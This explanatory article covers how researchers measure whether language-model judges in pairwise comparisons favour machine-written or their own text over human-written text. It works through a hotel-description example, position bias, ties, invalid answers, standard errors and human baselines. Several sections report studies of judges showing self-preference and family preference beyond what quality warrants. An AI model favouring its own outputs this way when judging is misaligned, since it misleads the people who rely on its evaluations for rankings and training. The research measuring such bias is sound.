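# Pairwise preferences of language models compared with human preferences: measuring agreement and bias toward human-written, machine-written or own text

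## What is being compared, and when a difference counts as bias

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People also use these models to evaluate writing, and a model used this way is called a judge. A judge can mark one text at a time or sort a whole list, but much research relies on pairwise judgements, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) defines as prompts to choose the better of two texts. Researchers give a judge many pairs in which a person wrote one text and a machine wrote the other, and count how often it chooses the machine's. They then do the same with people, using the same pairs. Much of the evidence on whether models favour machine-written text starts from these two counts, but researchers disagree about what the difference between them means.

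### A small example

In a blind comparison, a judge must choose the better of two texts without being told who wrote them. For example, a judge might compare two short descriptions of each of 100 hotels, one written by the owner and the other by a language model from the same list of facts. If the judge chooses the machine-written description for 70 of the hotels, its preference proportion for machine-written text is 70%.

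A group of people also reads the same 100 pairs blind, with one person reading each pair, and chooses the machine-written description 60 times. This 60% is the human baseline. The judge–human gap is the judge's share minus the people's share, here 70 − 60 = +10 percentage points. A positive gap means that the judge leans toward machine-written text compared with people, and a negative gap means that it leans toward human-written text.

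A judge's lean is always measured relative to the human readers' choices. If the readers had chosen the machine's text for 80 of the 100 hotels, the gap would be −10 points, and this judge would count as leaning toward human-written text even though it picked the machine's description for 70.

A preference proportion can also describe one pair. If ten people read the two texts for a single hotel and seven choose the machine's, the proportion for that pair is 70%. Preference proportions are less reliable than they look in this example, because judges often have a position bias, a tendency to choose the text shown first or the one shown second regardless of what it says, and people who read the same pair often disagree.

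For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in each occupation to rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by other experts and some by models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which makes it appealing to use a model instead. They also trained an automated grader to make the same choices. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) likewise uses a model to make blind comparisons between an AI system's work and an expert's. That study reports wins and ties together, so a figure above 50% does not necessarily mean that the judging model preferred the AI system's work more than half the time.

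In a blind comparison, nobody tells the evaluator who wrote which text, but the evaluator may still guess. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their experts could have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Where the practice comes from and who relies on it

The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wanted a faster and cheaper substitute for human evaluation of chatbots, and they treated human choices as the standard to match. They had already tried the idea in a blog post, and several other groups had tried it at about the same time, but nobody had studied it systematically. In their pairwise format, which is still widely used, the judge sees a question and two answers and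 picks the better one or declares a tie.

One of the main uses of pairwise preferences is ranking models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes its benchmark GDPval-AA in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One judge, drawn from a panel of three, compares two models' anonymous submissions for the same task. The company converts the judges' choices into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which the difference between two ratings corresponds to an expected share of wins. For another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, the company says it uses several judges to reduce bias toward submissions from a judge's own model or model family.

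Developers also train models on judges' choices. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a model toward the preferred ones. Training on AI feedback replaces the people with a judge. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites two well-known examples. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two samples under a written list of principles. In work by Lee and colleagues, an off-the-shelf model supplies the preferences used to train a reward model, a scoring program that steers the rest of the training. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a procedure without a reward model. The judge sees each pair twice, the researchers keep only the pairs on which the judge's two verdicts agree, and they train directly on the chosen and rejected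 texts.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) lists grading student essays, screening job applications and reviewing code among the tasks that models now do outside AI development. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) adds content moderation and industrial quality assurance. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models read two descriptions of a product and recommend one. They argue that if such a model favors machine-written text, people who write their own advertisements or applications lose out unless they pay a "gate tax", the price of having a good model do the writing.

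### Why more than half is not yet bias

The judge's 70% preference for the model's texts is not by itself evidence of bias, because the model may write better hotel descriptions than hotel owners do. If so, a perfect judge would also choose the model's texts most of the time, perhaps more often than 70%.

Researchers have repeatedly pointed out that measures of bias, sometimes including their own, do not hold quality constant. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, define preference bias as favouring certain outputs independently of their quality. They object to earlier tests that only asked a model to compare its own text with another model's, since the model may choose its own text because it is better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, report how often a medical judge ranks its own model's answer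 above a competitor's. They note that this figure does not hold quality constant, so they do not use it as their main measure.

A small formula shows how the two things get mixed up. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat the score that a judge gives a text as the text's true quality plus the judge's bias toward it. The probability that the judge chooses text A over text B is then

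P(A over B) = σ(δ + b)

where δ is the quality of A minus the quality of B, b is the judge's bias toward A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. They wrote this down for a judge comparing its own text with another model's, but the algebra is the same if A is the machine's hotel description and B is the owner's.

Suppose for simplicity that all 100 hotel pairs are alike. If the judge chooses the machine's text 70% of the time, δ + b is about 0.85, but these choices alone don't determine δ and b separately. The judge could be unbiased, with δ at 0.85, or the texts could be equally good, with b at 0.85. The judge could even be biased against the machine's texts: if they were so much better that a fair judge would choose them 80% of the time, δ would be about 1.39 and b about −0.54. Separating δ from b therefore requires outside information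 about δ. If people choose on quality alone, their 60% share gives a δ of about 0.41, which leaves a bias of about 0.44 toward the machine's texts.

The formula also shows that the judge–human gap, measured in percentage points, depends on how evenly matched the texts are as well as on the bias b. When two texts are equally good, a bias of 0.44 raises the judge's share from 50% to about 61%. When one text is so much better that a fair judge would choose it 95% of the time, the same bias adds less than two points. A small gap can therefore come from unevenly matched pairs as well as from a fair judge, and comparing gaps across different sets of texts is risky.

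Treating 50% as the neutral point is still possible, but it assumes that neither group of texts is better than the other. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) connects this issue to an older debate about fairness in automated decisions. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions for every group. It needs no record of the right decisions, but it assumes that the groups do not differ in what is being judged. Equal opportunity requires deserving cases to succeed equally often in every group, so someone has to say which cases are deserving. The paper uses equal opportunity, with people's choices as the record of which texts deserve to win, because a model judge is meant to replace human evaluators.

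### Where the outside verdict comes from

The reference verdict is the outside judgement of which text is better. Researchers get it from people's choices, answers they can check, or other models.

When no text is right or wrong, as with the hotels, people's choices are the natural reference. Laurito and colleagues attribute bias to a model only where it chooses machine-written text more often than people do. They reason that if machine prose carries some signal of quality, human readers should respond to it too, so the human share is a plausible upper limit on how much of the model's preference quality can explain. If the shares were equal, quality could still explain the model's preference. This reasoning depends on readers noticing what matters, and a hurried reader of scientific abstracts may not. People can also be biased. Laurito and colleagues allow for an "AI charisma" that works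 on humans too, and the gap between model and human choices cannot reveal a bias that both share.

Tasks with checkable answers provide a reference that doesn't depend on human taste. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems with known results, multiple-choice questions on facts, and programming tasks where running the code shows whether it works. They scored the judge only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A judge that chooses its own correct answer shows what they term legitimate self-preference, and one that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one shows harmful self-preference. Correctness is about as firm a reference as a judge can be measured against, but running tests can't settle which of two hotel descriptions is better, and people tend to want a judge's opinion most on tasks of that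 kind.

Other models' verdicts are inexpensive to collect and work for any kind of text. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues pool the choices of three strong models into what they call gold judgments and subtract the resulting share from the judge's own. This is the judge–human gap with models in place of people. Ansari and colleagues compare the rank an answer gets from the judge that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from outside judges, so the quality of the answer cancels out.

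However, any bias common to all the models also cancels out. Pooling helps if the individual biases are small or scatter around zero, as Chen and colleagues assume. That assumption is reasonable when testing whether one model favours its own text, but weak when testing whether models in general favour machine-written text, because the reference models may share that bias.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

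"Do models prefer AI text?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own experiment.

Bias can mean that judges favour machine-written over human-written text when nobody tells them which is which. The hotel example tests for this by measuring the gap between the judges' preferences and those of humans.

Another question is whether a judge favours its own output over that of other models. Here, machines may have written both texts. Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favour its own output beyond what the quality of that output warrants, but some papers use the term more loosely. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes it as favouring one's own outputs over other models', without the condition about quality, and notes that Zheng and colleagues had named the same thing self-enhancement bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*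 (2026) uses a strict definition, counting only the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model. A strong model that picks its own answers because they are right would look biased under the loose definition but not under the strict one.

Family preference is the same tendency toward the output of related models, such as those from one developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolates it by never showing a judge its own text. The paper tests whether a family's answers get more support from a judge in that family than from judges outside it.

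A study can easily mix the human-against-machine comparison with the own-against-other comparison by accident. If the model that wrote the 100 hotel descriptions is also the judge, the gap of +10 points could come from a preference for machine prose in general or for its own prose in particular. Having several models write the descriptions and several judge them helps to separate the two preferences.

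Attribution bias is a change in an evaluator's choice caused by the stated author when the text stays the same. Haverals and Martin paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Some evaluators saw no author, some saw the true author, and some saw the labels swapped, so that Queneau's passage carried the AI label. Attribution bias is measured as the share choosing the AI-written passage under swapped labels minus the share choosing it under true labels. A positive figure means that evaluators lean toward whichever passage is labeled human. (The judge–human gap has the opposite sign convention.) Because the passages are the same in both conditions, their quality cancels out, and the measure needs no reference verdict. Testing people under the same conditions can still show whether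 labels sway a judge more than a human reader.

The same judge can show opposite biases on these questions. Suppose the hotel judge chooses the machine's descriptions 70% of the time when blind, while people choose them 60% of the time. With true labels, the judge chooses them 50% of the time, and with swapped labels, 85%. This judge favors machine-written text by 10 points relative to people, and text labelled human by 35 points. It might still show no self-preference, if it treats its own descriptions the same as those of other models.

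## Turning a model's answers into a preference proportion

The hotel judge's 70% figure depends on what researchers ask it, how they read its replies and how they combine them. Reasonable choices at each step can change the figure by more than the 10-point gap in that example.

### From a prompt to a proportion

A researcher starts with a prompt that contains both texts and a question. In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) used a short prompt for slogans, poems and abstracts. Li gave the model the role of a senior evaluation expert, asked which text was better and allowed only "1" or "2" as a reply, which a program can read directly.

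Laurito and colleagues wanted prompts like those people give their AI assistants, so they let the model reply freely. They then sent the reply back to the model in a separate query that asked for the number of the chosen text. If the model didn't return a number, they recorded the answer as invalid.

The researcher then swaps the two texts and asks again, so each pair gets two verdicts. A verdict counts as 1 if it favors the machine's text and 0 if it favors the human's. The average of the two verdicts is the pair's preference proportion, and the average over all pairs is the proportion for the set.

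### Most likely answer, repeated samples or probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the reply is a single "A" or "B", researchers can simply take the more probable one. They can also let the model draw its answer at random according to the probabilities, ask many times and count. Or they can read the probabilities themselves and compute

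preference for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Dividing the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B" excludes any probability the model gives to other tokens. If "A" has a probability of 0.54 and "B" has 0.36, the preference for A is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60.

These methods can give different proportions. Suppose the judge gives the machine's description a probability of 0.60 for each of the 100 hotels, whichever description comes first. Taking the most likely answer gives the machine 100 wins out of 100, while sampling or reading the probabilities gives it about 60%. If people also choose the machine's text 60% of the time, the gap between the judge and people is 40 points when taking the most likely answer and about zero with the other methods.

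Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely answer (the mode) with the probability-weighted average (the mean), using four judges and two benchmarks with human preference labels. The mean agreed with the labels more often than the mode in 92 of 120 cases across pairwise judging and scoring.

When a judge can only answer A or B, the mean and the mode pick the same winner in any single order. The mean's advantage comes from combining the two orders. Suppose a judge's preference for the machine's text is 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The most likely answers contradict each other, which makes a tie, but the average preference is 0.65, so the machine's text wins. In a version that also allowed ties, combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B,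 a small model, from 56.7% to 73.1% on one benchmark. For GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, switching from mode to mean in pairwise choices raised accuracy by less than a point on the same benchmark.

Accuracy measures whether a judge picks the right winner in each pair, not how close it comes to the right proportion. Wang and colleagues also measured how far the small judge's figures were from the share of people who preferred each answer. The mean squared error was 0.144 using the mean and 0.192 using the mode, so the mean seems better for proportions too.

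Most deployed models do not expose the probabilities, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026). The probabilities are also much less useful when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise judgements fell from 0.065 to 0.002 when it did so. By the time the model reaches the verdict, its explanation has almost entirely determined the answer, although a different explanation might have led to the other one. To measure the uncertainty of a judge that reasons first, researchers have to sample the whole reply several times.

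Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided this problem by switching reasoning off and reading the probability of the first token. They warn that treating this probability as the model's preference is an assumption, since models that elaborate before answering can reach different conclusions. The probabilities are also a doubtful measure of how opinion varies among people. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites earlier evidence that they are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinions are.

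Sampling works with any model, but it takes many calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between trials, so the 13.6% probably includes some position bias and would be lower for more uneven pairs.

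Repeated calls are useful only if the model generates a new answer each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that the service relaying the calls had returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats. If Anand had missed this, he or she would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Position bias and the pull toward 50%

Anand had four judges compare twelve AI systems with a fixed baseline, in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and the difference reached 25 points for one system. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so position alone could produce an improvement of that size in a study that uses only one order. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for order.

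Position bias can favour either the first or the second text. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which position affected the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model chose the second text in both orders 794 times and the first text in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons, and its estimated position bias was close to zero. The direction can also differ between tests of the same model. GPT-4o-mini leaned toward the second text in this test, but Yagubyan found that it favoured the first.

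Showing both orders stops position from helping one kind of text, but it also hides part of the judge's preference. Laurito and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time whatever it says, and otherwise picks the machine's text 90% of the time. If the machine's text always came first, it would win 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% of the time. If it always came second, it would win 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. With both orders, the proportion is

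0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

When 80% of choices depend on position, those choices split evenly between the two kinds of text and pull the total toward 50%. A strong preference of 90% in the remaining choices then appears as a weak one of 58% overall. A judge that always chose the first text would score exactly 50%, regardless of the texts' quality.

### Counting only the pairs that content decides

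A pair shown in both orders has four possible outcomes if both answers are valid. The table shows these outcomes for 100 hotels and a judge like the one above.

| Choice in both orders | What decided it | Hotels | Pair's proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's text | Content | 18 | 1 |
| The human's text | Content | 2 | 0 |
| Whichever text came first | Position | 80 | 0.5 |
| Whichever text came second | Position | 0 | 0.5 |

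The raw share uses all 100 hotels and comes to 58%. The content-only share uses the 20 hotels where the judge chose the same text twice, and comes to 18/20, or 90%.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this method to the public records of Laurito and colleagues' experiments. Position decided between 8% and 84% of a run's items, with a median of 40%, across the 27 runs that recorded it. Removing those items changed a run's share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most.

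In one case Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, and position decided 72% of the items. Żatuchin gives the raw share choosing the model's text as 0.63, pulled down from 0.83. But if the 72% and 0.63 are right, the content-only share must be about 0.96, because the position-decided items contribute 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36 to the raw share and the remaining 0.27 has to come from the other 28% of items. The 0.83 matches the average raw share in the runs that Żatuchin compares with this one. Whether the content-only share is 0.83 or 0.96, the raw figure greatly understates how often the judge chose the model's text when content decided.

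The content-only share leaves out the pairs on which the judge's preference was too weak to overcome position, and these are not a random selection. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links inconsistent verdicts to pairs whose texts are close in quality. Li estimated that ChatGPT made errors in 13% of its comparisons of short poems. If every pair were equally prone to error, the two orders would give conflicting verdicts for 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of pairs. The actual figure was 39%, which suggests that the errors cluster in some pairs. A content-only share of 90% therefore describes the pairs on which the judge had a clear preference, and a fair human baseline would have to use the same pairs.

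Random variation also inflates the content-only share. A judge with no position bias that chooses the machine's text with probability 0.7 each time, independently, will choose that text twice for 49% of pairs and the human's text twice for 9%. The content-only share is 49/58, or 84%, although the judge's preference is 70% in either order. The other 42% of pairs appear to be decided by position, although the judge's choices differ only by chance. Repeating each order several times helps to distinguish position effects from chance.

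Statisticians can instead keep all the pairs and estimate the position bias. *DIAL* (2026) describes how to do this in a Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the earlier formula for quality and bias. With a term for position, the probability of choosing the machine's text becomes

P(machine) = σ(δ + b + βx)

where x is 1 if the machine's text comes first and −1 if it comes second, and β is the strength of the bias toward the first text. With δ + b at 0.85, which gave the hotel judge's 70%, a β of 2 changes the share to 95% in one order and 24% in the other, an average of 59%. Fitting the model to both orders recovers the 70%. Żatuchin also recommends recording the position in every trial and modelling its effect rather than removing the affected items. The estimate depends on the model's assumption that position shifts every pair by the same β, which a judge may not satisfy.

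### Ties and invalid answers

Suppose a model judging hotel texts gives 100 verdicts: 56 for the machine-written text, 24 for the human-written text and 20 for neither. Researchers can drop the 20, count each as half a win for each side, or keep them in the total without giving either side a win. The machine's share is then 56/80 = 70%, 66/100 = 66% or 56/100 = 56%, respectively. If human judges preferred the machine's text 60% of the time, the model's share would be 10 points higher, 6 points higher or 4 points lower than theirs.

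Counting a real tie as half a win for each text makes sense, since the judge found them equally good. Wang and colleagues similarly give a predicted tie half a point when they compute accuracy. If ties count only in the denominator, the proportion measures how often the machine's text wins outright, and 50% is no longer the neutral point.

Some researchers also treat contradictory verdicts as ties. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie, or asking a person, when swapping the order reverses the preference. Counting each tie as half a win gives the raw share, 58% in the earlier example, and dropping the ties gives the content-only share of 90%.

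Model judges seldom declare ties. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) showed four open models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The models could call a tie but did so for only 2% to 7% of the pairs. People may declare ties more often. In Laurito and colleagues' study, people could state no preference, while the prompts told the models to recommend one item. However researchers handle ties, they need to do it the same way for models and people.

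Invalid answers are harder to handle because nobody knows what the judge would have chosen. Laurito and colleagues left them out of the ratios and accepted invalid-answer rates of up to about 30%. Leaving them out does not bias the ratios if they are missing at random, but Żatuchin found a case where they probably were not. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs, with 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers, and the share choosing GPT-4's text rose from 0.54 to 0.66 to 0.70.

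If all three runs had 500 trials, as the published one did, the judge picked GPT-4's text about 258, 268 and 251 times and the human's text about 220, 138 and 107 times. Most of the rise in the preference proportion therefore came from invalid answers replacing choices for the human's text. Position bias also changed sharply between runs of this test, so the invalid answers may not be the whole cause. Even so, anyone who saw only the 0.70 would overestimate how often the judge picked GPT-4's summary.

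### The wording of the question

Small changes to a prompt can change the winner. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict differed in 25% of cases. Li tried leaving out the type of text, writing the prompt in Chinese and removing the opening instructions. Each edit changed the rate of contradictory verdicts by 24% to 30% of its original value, averaged over six models. Most models became less consistent, but Gemini became more consistent under two of the three edits.

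The wording of the prompt can also change what the researcher measures. A judge could reasonably give different answers to "Which description is better?", which is about the writing, and "Which hotel would you recommend?", which is about the hotel. Laurito and colleagues used one selection prompt for each kind of item, so their proportions are specific to those prompts as well as to the judges.

### Comparing two texts or scoring each alone

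Researchers can avoid position bias by having the judge score each text separately, then counting the higher score as a win. Separate scoring may also make judges less sensitive to style. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers and made the one the judge had rejected more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored the answers separately.

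Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that separate scores work better for some texts and direct comparison for others. On pairs where the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instructions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer 78% of the time with separate scores and 68% with direct comparison. For GPT-4o the figures were 88% and 86%. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people more often with direct comparison (69%) than with separate scores (52%).

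Judges that score each text separately may be less swayed by superficial differences partly because they miss many differences of any kind. In Tripathi and colleagues' study, judges gave both texts the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs that followed instructions equally well. Ties were correct there, but such a coarse scale could also miss a real preference between two good hotel descriptions.

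Anand's results support direct comparison. The study estimated how consistently a single judge could rank AI systems given unlimited test items, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pairwise judging scored 0.986, while separate scoring on a general 0–5 scale scored between 0.60 and 0.79 with the full panel of nine judges. The pairwise test was small, with 11 systems in the final analysis, but the lower end of its uncertainty range was still 0.934.

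These findings are compatible, because judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. If every judge prefers assertive prose, a pairwise test will measure that shared preference very consistently. This consistency makes the format useful for detecting a bias toward machine-written text, but the bias it finds may be larger than that of a judge scoring texts one by one.

### How many observations there really are

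A proportion needs a standard error, which estimates how much the figure would vary if researchers repeated the study. For n independent choices with proportion p, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose researchers show the hotel judge 100 pairs, 50 times in each order. That makes 10,000 trials, and for a proportion of 70% the formula gives a standard error of about half a percentage point.

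But there are still only 100 hotels. If the judge always chooses the machine's text for 70 of them and the human's for the other 30, the repeated verdicts add no information, and the standard error for hotels in general is about 4.6 percentage points, ten times larger. It is safer to average the verdicts on each hotel and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

Studies with several models can also underestimate standard errors if they treat every trial as independent. Żatuchin treated each combination of a writing model and a judging model as a cell, and measured how much the cells varied after accounting for overall differences between writers and between judges. For products, this variance was 3.7 times what independent trials would produce, compared with 1.1 times for paper abstracts and 7.4 times for films. Standard errors based on trials would therefore be too small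 by a factor of about 1.9 for products and 2.7 for films. An analysis by trial put an apparent preference of models for their own text almost four standard errors from zero, but a test that used cells found no clear effect.

Adding trials does not fix this, because much of the variation comes from differences between models and between runs. Anand similarly concludes that adding judges can average out one judge's particular reaction to one system, but adding test items cannot. The right unit to count depends on the claim. The 100 hotels may be enough to describe how one judge treats hotel descriptions, but support for a claim about language models in general depends on the number of models, which is five or six in many studies.

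Averaging can also hide disagreement among individual choices. When Wasson and colleagues had five models compare moral violations in pairs, reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether there was a consistent ranking at all, in 26 of 30 sets. Yet after they averaged over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

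## The human baseline and how much it varies

In practice, a human baseline like the 60% in the hotel example is also an estimate. It depends on who reads the descriptions, how many people read each pair and how researchers combine the votes.

### Collecting the votes

Most studies recruit people with relevant training, crowd workers from sites such as Prolific, or both. Experts cost more, so studies usually assign fewer of them to each pair. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had three trained writers and about 20 general readers judge each pair of literary excerpts. They paid the writers $75 for ten quality comparisons and the general readers about $15 an hour. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had two volunteer language-technology researchers judge each pair of passages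 from research papers.

Human judges need some of the same precautions as models. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences for text and audio, warns that binary choices are especially prone to recency bias, a tendency to prefer whichever item came last. Chakrabarty and colleagues randomised the order on every trial. They also asked for a short written explanation of each choice, and excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI write their explanations. The last check matters a lot for a human baseline, because a crowd worker who pastes both texts into a chatbot may report the chatbot's preference.

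Researchers also have to decide whether readers may decline to choose. In a forced choice, a reader who sees no difference must still pick one text, and random picks pull the proportion toward 50%. An even split can then mean that nobody noticed a difference, or that everyone did but they disagreed about which text was better. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes listening tests with a "no preference" option, which separates the two cases. The option departs from the international standard ISO 5495, and researchers still debate its effects.

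Miletić and Falk used a four-point scale with no neutral point, running from a strong preference for one text to a strong preference for the other. Participants they interviewed afterwards were less confident about their slight preferences, so some of those ratings may be close to guesses.

Researchers have to decide how to count people's ties, as they do with a judge's. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) splits each tie evenly between the two texts. Lee (2026) drops ties in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* but reports that they are most common where people's overall preference is weak, and that other ways of counting them shrink the estimated preference. Dropping ties therefore makes people's preferences look stronger than they are.

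### What a majority vote removes

Many datasets keep only the winner of each pair. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) notes that this discards the minority's answers and the size of the winner's lead. Keeping only the winner also requires some outside rule for ties. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase differences between annotators.

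Majority voting can also change the baseline itself. Suppose that for every hotel, 60% of people would prefer the machine's description. If one person reads each pair, the machine wins about 60% of the hotels. If three people read each pair and the majority decides, it wins

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or about 65%. With 51 readers per pair it wins about 93%. The judge's 70% would then be 10 points above the human baseline with one reader, 5 points above it with three and 23 points below it with 51, although people's tastes are the same each time. Averaging the votes gives about 60% however many people read each pair, so a judge's preference proportion should be compared with an average of votes and not with a count of majorities.

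### How many readers a proportion needs

The standard error formula for a judge's proportion also applies to human readers. For one pair of texts, n is the number of readers and p is the share of all possible readers who would choose the machine-written text.

| Readers per pair | Standard error if p = 50% | Standard error if p = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.9 points | 26.5 points |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 14.5 points |
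| 50 | 7.1 points | 6.5 points |

Three votes give very little information about a single pair. If people in general are evenly split, three readers will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that three or four raters per item were enough for moderate reliability, and used about nine. Reliability here means how well averaged ratings distinguish the items in a set, so reaching that threshold doesn't make a three-vote proportion precise for any one item.

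Errors on individual pairs partly cancel out over a whole set. As with a judge's repeated trials, 1,000 votes give a more precise overall result when spread over 1,000 hotels than over 100 hotels with ten readers each. Only the second design, however, shows how much people disagree about the same hotel.

With 100 hotels and one reader per hotel, the human share of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the judge's share of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the two shares were independent, the 10-point gap between them would have a standard error of 6.7 points, too large to rule out a true gap of zero. But both shares come from the same hotels, so researchers should compute the standard error from the difference at each hotel. This error is usually somewhat smaller.

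Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed to show that people prefer one side at all:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here δ is the distance of the true share from 50%, and n is the number of votes that gives a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. A human share of 60% needs about 263 votes, and one of 56% needs about 731. Telling a human share of 60% from a judge's 70% takes roughly 470 independent votes from each, by the standard formula for two proportions. Lee treats these numbers as best cases because votes that depend on one another, such as several from the same reader, carry less information.

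Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. The sampling error on that figure is a small fraction of a percentage point, but people who take *New York Times* quizzes may not represent the population a study needs as its baseline.

### The same excerpts, read by experts and by the public

Chakrabarty and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how much the choice of readers matters, because both of their groups of readers judged the same texts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing at leading US universities. They wrote 150 excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the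 same instructions and 20 sample passages as the writers. The researchers call this in-context prompting, since the models got no extra training.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific then judged the excerpts, though no writer judged their own work. In blind forced choices, they picked the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The two rounds produced 10,920 judgements.

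The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Here the odds ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so with a share p choosing the AI excerpt it equals

(p / (1 − p))²

Squaring the odds makes preferences look larger than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to readers choosing the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the human one 73%, though the paper describes it as an eightfold preference for human writing. The paper's predicted shares for the fine-tuned model fit this formula. The shares for in-context prompting in the table below were calculated from the reported odds ratios with the same formula. Kappa measures agreement between readers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

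| Task | MFA readers: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompting, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

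Under in-context prompting, MFA readers preferred the human-written text for writing quality, while general readers leaned toward the AI text. The study's 95% intervals, converted to the share of choices favoring AI text, run from about 20% to 35% for MFA readers and from 55% to 59% for general readers, so sampling error can't explain the difference. General readers barely agreed with one another about individual pairs, and their lean toward AI text is detectable only because there were so many votes.

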